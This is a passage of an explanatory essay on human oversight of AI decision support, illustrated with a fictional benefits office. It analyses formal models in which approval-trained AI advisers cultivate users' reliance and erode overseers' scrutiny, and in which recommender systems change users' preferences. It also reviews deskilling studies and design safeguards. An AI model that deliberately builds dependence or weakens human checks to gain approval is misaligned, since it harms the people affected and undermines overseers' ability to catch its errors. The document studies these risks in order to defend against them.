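Whether an adviser would build reliance depends on its reward. Oberman assumes that training rewards approval, and that a person who relies on the adviser second-guesses it less and so rates the same answer more highly. Approval in a round is q + α·ε, where q depends on the message and α depends on how much reliance adds to approval.

The adviser can *answer*, which earns the highest q and builds no reliance, or *cultivate*, which loses c of approval now but raises ε. If it then only answers, a cultivating message earns back

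γ·α·η·(1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

in later approval. The message adds η(1 − ε) to reliance, each unit of reliance earns α per round, and the denominator sums the later rounds, allowing for fading and discounting. Setting this equal to c, with no reliance at the start, gives the threshold

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

The best policy is to always answer when γ is below the threshold γ*, and to cultivate reliance before answering when γ is above it. With α = 1, c = η = 0.1 and no fading, γ* is 0.5. At γ = 0.45, the optimal adviser only answers. At γ = 0.55, it cultivates twice, which raises reliance from 0 to 0.19, and then only answers. At γ = 0.99, it keeps cultivating until reliance is about 0.99. The reward weights are the same in all three cases, so a test of a model's behavior in short conversations alone could miss the problem.

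Oberman's best-known figures come from slower cultivation, with η = 0.01, γ = 0.95 and no fading. Reliance starts each session at zero. A cultivating message in the first round loses the adviser 0.1 and gains back about 0.097 in a 15-round session or about 0.102 in a 16-round session, so the optimal adviser never cultivates in the shorter session but does in the longer one.

The contrast is less alarming than it sounds because the harm grows gradually with the length of the relationship, even though the incentive to cultivate reliance has a sharp threshold. By the same formulas, the adviser in the 16-round session gains overall from only one cultivating message, which raises reliance to 1%. With no limit on the session, the optimal adviser would cultivate for 64 rounds in a row and leave reliance at about 47%.

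### What the model leaves out

In Oberman's model, a person either obeys the message or acts as if she hadn't read it. The model excludes using the advice to form a plan of her own. A driver might infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead, and choose a different detour. A caseworker might see a flag about income and phone the employer, as the office would want. The model therefore describes a caseworker who alternates between copying flags and ignoring them, and leaves out one who weighs them against the file.

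Oberman shows that a person who can reason from the messages can guarantee at least as much as one who can't, so his limits overstate her loss. He leaves open whether her guarantee still falls steadily as ε rises. At full reliance the two are equally powerless, because neither ever acts on her own plan.

The model also keeps the person's goals fixed. Oberman treats changes in what she wants as a separate problem for later work.

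In the model, reliance depends on how much the adviser cultivates it, not on how good the advice is. This suits a worst-case analysis, but real people can also become less reliant on good advice, as the self-perceived experts did in Wolczynski and colleagues' personal finance experiment. Oberman calls his equation for reliance a deliberate caricature, and reading it as a forecast would be a mistake.

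In Sharma and colleagues' study, Claude users gave high ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, which is some indirect support for the assumption that reliance raises approval. But those ratings don't show that the same person rates the same answer more highly once she depends on the chatbot, which is the effect that α represents.

### Which safeguards hold up

Oberman proves that it isn't enough to check before launch that people aren't very reliant and that no single message can move them far. Under the mixture, a message can shift behaviour by at most the current ε, so every message passes the check while ε keeps rising. No limit calculated from reliance at launch, without regard to how long the relationship will last, can rule out a nearly total loss.

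His theorems support two other safeguards, each for a different purpose.

A *cap* set from outside the conversation keeps ε below a fixed level whatever the adviser does. For example, an office could show flags on only a fifth of its claims, so that caseworkers decide the rest without them. A cap limits how much of the guarantee the person loses, but the adviser still has an incentive to cultivate reliance up to the cap.

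A *reset* returns reliance to a baseline after a set number of rounds. If that number is small enough, the adviser never gains from cultivating reliance. But a reset doesn't limit how reliant someone can become within a session. If η were 0.10, an adviser that cultivated reliance throughout a 15-round session could raise it from zero to about 77% by the last round.

Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but wiping a chatbot's memory leaves the caseworker's intact, and much of her reliance is habit. She may return the next morning as trusting as she was the evening before. The model allows for a baseline above zero, but the result about sessions of 15 and 16 rounds assumes that her reliance starts from zero each time. An office would need evidence that her reliance falls between sessions.

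Neither safeguard reverses harm the advice has already caused. Suppose a person follows the advice 5% of the time, the most a cap allows, and following it once leads to a state she can't leave. After 50 rounds, the chance that she has avoided that state is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. In the benefits office, a claimant who lost her home after her benefits were wrongly stopped doesn't get it back when the caseworker becomes more independent.

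Both safeguards also have drawbacks, since a cap blocks good advice along with bad, and a reset throws away useful context. The people who set the cap may also rely on AI systems, in which case the cap isn't fully independent of the systems it limits.

### Why training on approval rewards influence

Reinforcement learning can favour influence that nobody intended, as can the vendor's practice of keeping whichever screen produces more stops. Training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, whether a confident summary won approval because it was correct or because the reviewer stopped checking.

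*Causal influence diagrams* make it possible to spot this kind of incentive before training. They add two kinds of node to an ordinary causal diagram, one for an agent's decisions and one for its utility, the quantity that training rewards. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, used them to work out which variables an agent could have an incentive to observe and which it could have an incentive to control. A simple diagram for the benefits office would be:

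```
recommendation (A) ------> handling of the claim (S) -----> approval (U)
        |                                                       ^
        |                                                       |
        +---------> caseworker's reliance (Z) ------------------+
```

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable when it can get more utility by controlling that variable. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use the rule that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. The lower route in the diagram is such a chain, so training on approval can reward control over the caseworker's reliance. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is; working that out requires numbers such as Oberman's α and c.

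Farquhar and colleagues call a variable *delicate* if it is hard to say what value it should have and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. Reliance fits this description, since nobody can say exactly how much a caseworker should rely on the system. They propose leaving the system's influence on the delicate variable out of its reward. During training, the developer calculates the reward as if the variable had the value it would have had under some default action. In Oberman's model, the adviser would then lose c of approval by sending a cultivating message and gain nothing in return, so the optimal adviser would always answer.

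This removes the incentive, but the system may still increase reliance as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues also need the delicate variable to be *stable*, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable. An overseer's reliance probably isn't, because months of accurate flags can make her careless even if nobody optimised the flags for that.

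Beyond a single step, experiments can't in general identify the effects the developer has to separate, so the developer needs a model of how the overseer's reliance develops over time. Mistakes in that model carry over into training.

(Later work has made the diagrams more flexible. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend them to repeated decisions by agents with limited memory and attention. That could suit a tired caseworker, but their examples come from economics, such as saving and the formation of habits.)

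### When the system can change what people want

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) take up the question that Oberman leaves aside. Developers usually model a person's preferences as one fixed function. Carroll and colleagues let the function change over time, partly because of the system's actions, and ask which version of the person the system should serve.

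In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. He hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into someone who likes such material, so each later exposure scores +100. The sum of his reactions is therefore negative after one exposure, zero after two and positive from the third. As in Oberman's model, a system that maximises this sum gains from influencing him if the relationship lasts long enough. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for people who can change once and can't change back. If the changed person yields a higher average reward in the long run, a system with a long enough horizon will have an incentive to change them.

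Designing a system to look only one step ahead rules out slow forms of influence and removes the incentive for others, but it also makes the system ignore long-term harms. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes trust later, so such a system will recommend it, while one that looks further ahead may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

They also compare eight possible goals for a system whose user can change.

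| Goal | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Her earlier objections don't count at all |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in views that she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | The system can't help her to do better than that |
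| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the system leaves her development unchanged | Often the system may do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every one she might come to have must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

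Carroll and colleagues conclude that each goal either invites unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They liken the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback to the final-reward goal, because people judge a response after reading it. By then, flattery, an authoritative tone or an omission may already have influenced their judgment.

The benefits office is in a better position than Bob's recommender, because whether a claimant committed fraud doesn't depend on what the caseworker has come to want. A developer could train the system on verified outcomes instead of her approval, which would remove the lower route in the diagram. But the office would have to find out the truth about enough claims, including those where nobody complained.

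*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes how the problem could reinforce itself when developers train on approval. A tired overseer accepts an explanation because it reads fluently. The developer counts her approval as a success, and the next version produces smoother summaries and simpler plans, which give later overseers less reason to look closely. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and doesn't measure it. For one link in the loop, it cites evidence that chatbots validate users more often than human judges do, and that people prefer and trust the chatbots that do this most.

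### Loss of skill and loss of will

An overseer can become a weaker check by losing *skill*, so that she misses a bad flag even when she tries to spot it, or by losing *will*, so that she could still spot it but no longer looks or no longer minds. The two look alike from outside. Oberman's ε and Carroll's changing preferences both concern the will. Skill would enter Oberman's model through T₀, what the person achieves on her own, but he holds T₀ fixed. He notes that in reality it would decline with disuse, even if the system had no incentive to make anyone reliant. A reset wouldn't restore the lost skill.

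Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the practice operators need for when it fails. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, applies this argument to a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. This is plausible, but the article offers no new data on whether it happens.

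The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors do worse without AI after working with it. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

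A drop of that size matters to patients. But the colonoscopies were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so according to the review, the season, other changes over time or a different mix of patients might explain the drop.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. The 13 doctors they studied performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp that looked 5 millimetres or larger.

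| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Neither group's rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before. Three of the experienced doctors got better between the first and last phases, and three got worse.

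The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the unassisted colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the harm may be temporary. The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the confidence interval (an odds ratio of 0.76) would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Since AI hadn't improved these doctors' results, they may never have relied on it much.

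The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so the inexperienced ones may have improved simply because they had another year or more of practice. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial counted polyps by their apparent size, a less established measure than confirmed adenomas. Pedersen and colleagues mention a Japanese study in which detection without AI held up over three years, but they think practice over such a long period makes that result hard to interpret too.

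Even if AI caused the Polish drop, it might not be a loss of skill. Doctors who had got used to a screen that marks growths may have searched less carefully when it didn't. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the image when the software was on. Such a habit could disappear soon after the software is removed. But a quick recovery wouldn't prove that the skill had survived. The Norwegian doctors practised without AI throughout the last phase, so they could have regained lost skill during it, and an average over the whole phase could hide a bad first month.

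To tell whether overseers have lost the skill to check a system's recommendations or only the will or time to do so, researchers would have to test the same people under different conditions. A benefits office could give caseworkers some old claims without flags, plenty of time and a good reason to get them right, and also slip some wrong flags into their ordinary work. Caseworkers who solved the old claims but let the wrong flags through would still have the skill and could quickly start checking again. If they also failed on the old claims, though they had once been good at them, telling them to read the files more carefully wouldn't help much, because they wouldn't recognize the errors.

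## How to design decision support so that the overseer's judgement counts

A benefits office can limit a recommendation's influence on a caseworker before she sees the flag, on the screen that shows it, after she has decided, or through the way the office organises the work. Most of these measures take time. Some make caseworkers more independent of the system but no more accurate, so the office has to measure independence and accuracy separately.

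### An audit on closed claims

Suppose, as an illustration, that the office takes 1,000 closed claims for which it has since established the truth. It gives each claim to one caseworker with the system's recommendation and to another without it. The system is wrong in 10% of the claims. Caseworkers err in 15% of claims when unaided, in 5% when they see a correct recommendation and in 45% when they see a wrong one.

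| Errors made by | 900 claims the system gets right | 100 claims the system gets wrong | All 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers without the system | 135 | 15 | 150 (15%) |
| Caseworkers with the system | 45 | 45 | 90 (9%) |
| The system alone | 0 | 100 | 100 (10%) |

Caseworkers and the system together do better than either alone. But a wrong recommendation triples the caseworkers' error rate, from 15% to 45%. The recommendations prevent 90 errors and cause 30, and an office that looked only at the total number of errors would miss the 30 that the recommendations caused.

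Many researchers also look mainly at totals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, found that accuracy was the most common measure. Some studies count how often people agree with the system, which has the same weakness as counting overrides. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This could mean that the tool was good or that the officers had stopped using their own judgement.

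The audit also shows when the combination is worth having. If the system is wrong in a share q of claims and the caseworkers' error rates stay the same, their error rate with the system is

0.05(1 − q) + 0.45q = 0.05 + 0.40q

Reviewers using the system make fewer mistakes than either would alone only if the system is wrong between about 8.3% and 25% of the time. If it is wrong more often, the office would do better with unaided reviewers, whose error rate is 15%. If it is wrong less often, the office would make fewer mistakes by following the system without review.

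The table is based on the assumption that unaided caseworkers err equally often on both groups of claims, but they may err more often on the claims that the system gets wrong. If unaided caseworkers got 40 of those 100 claims wrong, the recommendations would account for only five of the 45 errors. The office should therefore compare decisions on the same claims with and without the recommendation, as in this audit. It should also choose the claims at random and investigate all of them, because otherwise most of the claims with known answers will be ones that somebody already suspected.

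One audit gives little information about individual staff. If a caseworker accepts nine of 20 wrong recommendations, her true rate of accepting them could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 65%. The results are better suited to comparing designs than to ranking staff.

### Before the recommendation appears

The office could have the caseworker read the file and record "stop" or "continue" before she sees the flag. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts automatic acceptance of the AI's answer, for instance by making people wait for it or commit to their own first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two kinds of simple explanation and with no AI, in an experiment with 199 people. Forcing reduced overreliance compared with the explanations, and on average it helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it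 helped others.

Forcing may also make people reject good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing functions reduced reliance on correct predictions as well as incorrect ones. This matters because correct recommendations are much more common. Suppose forcing cut the caseworkers' error rate on wrong recommendations from 45% to 30%, but raised it on correct ones from 5% to 7%. They would rely less on the recommendations but make 93 errors in 1,000 claims instead of 90.

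Forcing doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative chatbots, cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions (n = 373) in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people less inclined to effortful thinking. An office therefore can't assume that forcing will help the staff who most need it. *AI Watchdog* also reports that no known study has tested forcing as a defence against manipulation in longer AI conversations.

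Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, identify a limit that remains even when forcing works. The person's analysis and the system's stay separate, so she still has to make sense of the output after the fact, now anchored in her own prediction. (Experiments that vary the order of judgement could show which anchor does more harm.)

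Recording a judgement first also takes time, because the caseworker can no longer use the flag to skip most of the file. If the office asked for written judgements only on flagged claims, the request would reveal the flag, so it would also have to ask for them on enough unflagged claims to prevent this.

Designers can also withhold advice where it doesn't help. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) note in *The Value of AI Advice* that advice can improve an expert's decision only when it contradicts her, and that contradictions take time to resolve. Their system therefore learns when its advice is likely to be worth that time, and otherwise gives none. In tests on real data with simulated human behaviour, it added more value than other advisers and avoided making the expert worse off. The simulation was based on research into how people take advice, but it can't show how a real caseworker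 would react.

Given the audit's figures, the office should withhold recommendations on any type of claim where the system is wrong more than a quarter of the time. If it were wrong in 40% of claims from self-employed people with irregular incomes, for example, caseworkers would err in 21% of those claims with its help and 15% without it. The screen would have to show "no recommendation for this type of claim", since a caseworker might take a missing banner as a sign that the claim is clean.

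The system in *The Value of AI Advice* estimates how likely a particular expert is to accept a piece of advice, and it learns to give advice that is both accurate and convincing to her. It is meant to improve decisions, and it isn't designed to favour a particular verdict. An office should still treat this feature with caution, because estimates of what she will accept could also be used to steer her towards a chosen verdict. And if the system's estimates of accuracy are wrong, it will give her convincing but wrong advice.

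### On the screen

Explanations are the most familiar way to make a recommendation easier to check, but they often make people more willing to accept it. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices were significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

Explanations seem to help when checking them is easier than doing the task. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only under that condition in five studies with 731 participants. The line on the caseworker's screen about an employer's records isn't easy enough to check if she has to request the records from another department. It might be if one click opened the employer's entry, with its date and the worker's date of birth next to the claimant's. Similarly, *Show me the evidence*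 (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, cites a question-answering experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot listed its sources.

A more radical design shows evidence for and against each possibility and gives no verdict. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested it on 290 people, who judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. The puzzles included misleading cues, and the simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Participants had no AI, a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools to explore alternatives, or the evidence alone.

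Benk and Miller used signal detection theory to separate how well people told the two kinds of puzzle apart from how much evidence they required before saying that the theme was present. Their measure of the required evidence is the *criterion*,

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of real themes that people accept, F is the share of false themes they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means people say "present" more readily.

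| Condition | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the conditions. Adding tools for exploring alternatives didn't undo the effect of the recommendation, and knowing more about such puzzles didn't protect people from it. In the benefits office, a lower threshold for stopping payments could lead to more wrongful stops and fewer missed frauds without changing the total number of errors.

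Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations lower people's standard of evidence, while evidence without a verdict leaves it about the same. The data fit that reading but don't establish it. People without AI rarely answered that a theme was present. If the simulated AI gave that answer more often, anyone who sometimes followed it would have a lower c, even if their own standard hadn't changed. The estimate for evidence alone is also about half as large as that for a bare recommendation, so it may reflect a smaller shift in the same direction. People who had only the evidence took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who had only a recommendation.

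The office could also ask the caseworker a question before she accepts the output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before deciding whether its draft was ready. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to work out what would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both may have been useless or even harmful. Users found the what-if question more helpful, though, so an office that chose prompts by asking its staff might pick the less effective one.

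For a fraud flag, the equivalent question is "What has to be true for this mismatch to mean fraud?" The record has to be current and belong to the claimant, and a phone call would settle both points.

*Reflection machines* turn such questions into a conversation. They use the case data and the person's own analysis to ask why the system made its recommendation, whether another reading is possible, and what the system may have missed. Jovchevski and colleagues think they carry less risk of automation bias than other systems because they ask questions rather than assert facts. But a question also directs attention. A caseworker asked "Could this record belong to someone else?" would turn to different pages of the file than one asked "Could the claimant be hiding a second job?"

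Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that the machines don't suit decisions people must make within seconds, and that answering the machines' questions could become another routine. They suggest unpredictable follow-up questions based on what the person wrote. They also warn that over months the person and the machine may adapt to each other until the questions no longer challenge her.

A *defeater* is a signal on the screen that gives a reason to doubt the recommendation. An *undercutting* defeater casts doubt on the data or the processing, such as "this employer's record is seven weeks old". A *rebutting* defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion, such as "bank statements show no payments from this employer". Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias. For the benefits office, undercutting defeaters may be at least as useful, because an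 out-of-date record or a shared name is what makes an honest claimant look guilty.

Their analysis is conceptual, so the size of the benefit is still unknown. Too many defeaters could overload the caseworker or teach her to dismiss them. A system also can't warn her about a flaw that neither it nor its developers have detected, so a recommendation shown without defeaters may look safer than it is.

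*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task, so these measures can't simply be ranked. It recommends evaluating the measures by users' performance and recovery from errors, as well as their trust and confidence. In the audit, the caseworkers recovered from 55 of the 100 wrong recommendations.

### After the first judgement

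An overseer who can only accept or reject has few ways to find out whether the system is wrong. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes further options, such as changing the data or threshold for the current case and seeing what the system then recommends. The caseworker could remove the doubtful employer's record and check whether the flag disappears, which would show that the flag depends on that record.

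In another of Herrmann's examples, a plant operator deliberately ignores a warning that a pump is about to fail. She has a spare ready and wants to learn how reliable the warnings are. An office could run the same test by continuing some flagged payments while it investigates, provided it can recover the money. This costs something whenever a flag is right, but it gives the office the known answers that its audits need. Herrmann thinks interventions should be exceptional, and that a system that needs constant correction should be reconfigured or replaced.

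A second reader can catch what the first one misses. The EDPS distinguishes *sequential* review, where the second reader sees the first one's decision, from *parallel* review, where neither sees the other's. Parallel review removes the first reader's influence on the second, but both may still have seen the same flag from the AI system.

The audit's figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose the system wrongly flags an honest claimant, the payment stops only if both readers choose "stop", and the readers' errors are independent. If both see the flag, they wrongly stop 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, of such claims. If the second reader doesn't see it, they wrongly stop 0.45 × 0.15, or about 7%. But requiring both readers to choose "stop" would let more fraud through. For correctly flagged fraud, the chance that at least one reader chooses "continue" rises from 5% with a single reader to about 10%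 if both see the flag and 19% if the second doesn't. The office could phone the employer when the readers disagree, which is slower but doesn't automatically favour either error.

These figures understate wrongful stops, because two people who learned the job from the same banners tend to make the same mistakes. Second readers are also expensive. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang note that having two radiologists read each image improves accuracy, but that clinics in the United States haven't widely adopted it because of the cost. A benefits office could use second readers only for decisions to stop a payment.

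If only overrides need a written justification, caseworkers have a reason to avoid them, so the office should also ask for reasons when caseworkers accept a recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Skitka and colleagues (2000) in which people followed fewer wrong prompts and missed fewer problems that the system hadn't flagged when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Holding them accountable for a separate tracking task didn't help.

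Since acceptances far outnumber overrides, writing a full justification for every acceptance would take a lot of time, and the justifications would soon turn into standard phrases. It might be enough for the caseworker to name one piece of evidence from outside the system's output whenever she stops a payment. A caseworker who never opens the file would have no such evidence to name unless she invented it.

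The claimant often has the missing evidence. She may know, for example, that she never worked for the employer that reported paying her. If the office tells her which record caused the flag and waits ten days before stopping the payment, she can send proof while the decision is still open. The EDPS says that explanations should allow people to understand, review and challenge a decision. A notice reading "an employer reported paying you in March" does that, unlike "our system found an irregularity". The delay means paying some fraudsters for ten more days. Claimants who are ill, read the language poorly or distrust the office may not reply, so the office shouldn't treat silence as an admission.

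### How the office runs the work

These measures help only if the caseworker has time to use them. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which people from psychology and computer science checked an AI's grading of student answers. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes, concentrate on borderline cases, or pick tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

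Looking for typical mistakes and borderline cases is a sensible way to use limited time. Choosing tests because they're enjoyable probably isn't sensible, because they may not reveal the AI's errors. Participants also wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI decides, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues designed the workshops to find out what overseers need, so the results can't show that meeting those needs reduces errors.

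The authority to override a system may have little effect if managers discourage overseers from exercising it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. The EDPS reports that advisers could override it, but that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records, much as the fictional office does. Employees were supposed to review the resulting debt notices, but many issued them without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume.

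Penalties for wrong overrides would do similar damage. In the audit, the caseworkers override the system in 100 of the 1,000 claims and are right in 55 of them. If the office reprimanded them for every wrong override but never for a wrong acceptance, nearly half of their overrides would lead to a reprimand, and they could avoid reprimands by always agreeing with the system. Yet they make just as many errors, 45, by accepting wrong recommendations. The office should judge both kinds of error by the same standard and over many claims, which means tolerating some overrides that turn out badly.

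To keep their skills, caseworkers need to practise without the system. If the office hides the recommendation on a fifth of all claims, its overall error rate in the audit rises from 9% to 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 15%, or 10.2%, slightly worse than the system alone. This practice is worthwhile only if it prevents a larger loss later, and because the colonoscopy studies conflict, the size of that loss is uncertain. Practising on closed claims would be safer, because mistakes on them harm nobody.

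Airports use *Threat Image Projection* to keep screeners alert. It inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A benefits office could similarly mix closed claims with wrong flags into the daily queue, as long as decisions on them couldn't affect real payments. The risk is that staff learn to recognise the planted claims and save their attention for them. The EDPS also cites research in which seeing a system fail during training reduced automation bias.

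The office should set limits before it has an interest in the outcome. It could cap how many claims carry a flag and decide what audit result would make it suspend the flags. The EDPS proposes that organisations should presume a process is automated where people rely heavily on recommendations, and apply effective oversight accordingly. An office that adopted this rule could no longer cite the caseworker's click as evidence that a person had decided.

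### Proposals to replace individual sign-off

Some critics think better screens and schedules won't be enough. Himmelreich argues that people who know they misjudge which cases are hard should bind themselves in advance to following the AI. He adds that if they won't, third parties may bind them.

On the audit's figures, if caseworkers always deferred to a system that is wrong in 10% of claims, the error rate would rise from 9% to 10%. In the second office, where the system is wrong in 5% of claims, always deferring would lower the rate from 7% to 5%. Himmelreich is right that insisting on human review there means accepting more mistakes, and anyone who defends the review has to say what benefit justifies them.

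One answer is protection against errors that fall repeatedly on the same people. If the system confuses claimants who share a common surname, full deference gives them no protection, however low the average error rate is. The average may also get worse without anyone noticing once nobody checks. Deference therefore needs regular audits, and it makes most sense for narrow types of claim where the audits show that people do worse than the system. (For benefit decisions, the law may also guarantee the claimant a human review.)

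Ben Green wants to move the safeguard from the individual to the institution. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people can't perform the oversight that policies expect of them, and that their presence makes flawed systems look legitimate. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could adopt the system. The EDPS describes a related proposal by Johann Laux, based on *institutionalised distrust*. The proposal includes rotating supervisors, involving several people in decisions, publishing tests of how well oversight performs, and allowing people to challenge it in court.

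Green makes a strong case against relying on a caseworker's sign-off when nobody has tested whether it catches errors. A caseworker can't tell from one file that the system is wrong about a whole group, and she can't decide to withdraw it. An institution can do both, so its review can replace individual sign-off as the main evidence that a system is safe to use. But a person still has to look at each claim to notice an exception, such as recorded income that belongs to someone else. Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards doesn't help a claimant whose case wasn't in the sample.

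The third proposal focuses on the claimant. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Eugene Yu Ji objects that debates about oversight centre on the professional who uses the system. He thinks it matters just as much whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it. Even if a caseworker exercises independent judgement, the claimant could still learn about the decision only when her rent payment bounces.

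Ji also sees limits in *recourse*, which usually means telling someone what she would have to change to get a different result. Recourse leaves the system's categories unchanged. It suits a loan applicant who can pay off a debt, but the honest claimant has nothing about herself to change. She needs a change to the record, or to the rule that treats every mismatch as a sign of fraud. Claimants could help write that rule, for instance by sitting on the panel that decides which mismatches justify a flag.

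The claimant can't have complete control, because a fraudster would use it too, so someone else still has to weigh her evidence. Even a successful challenge can't undo everything. Ji argues that institutions should acknowledge and repair the alternatives that a failed decision has closed off. If a claimant lost her flat while the office corrected its records, paying the missed benefits would be only part of that repair.
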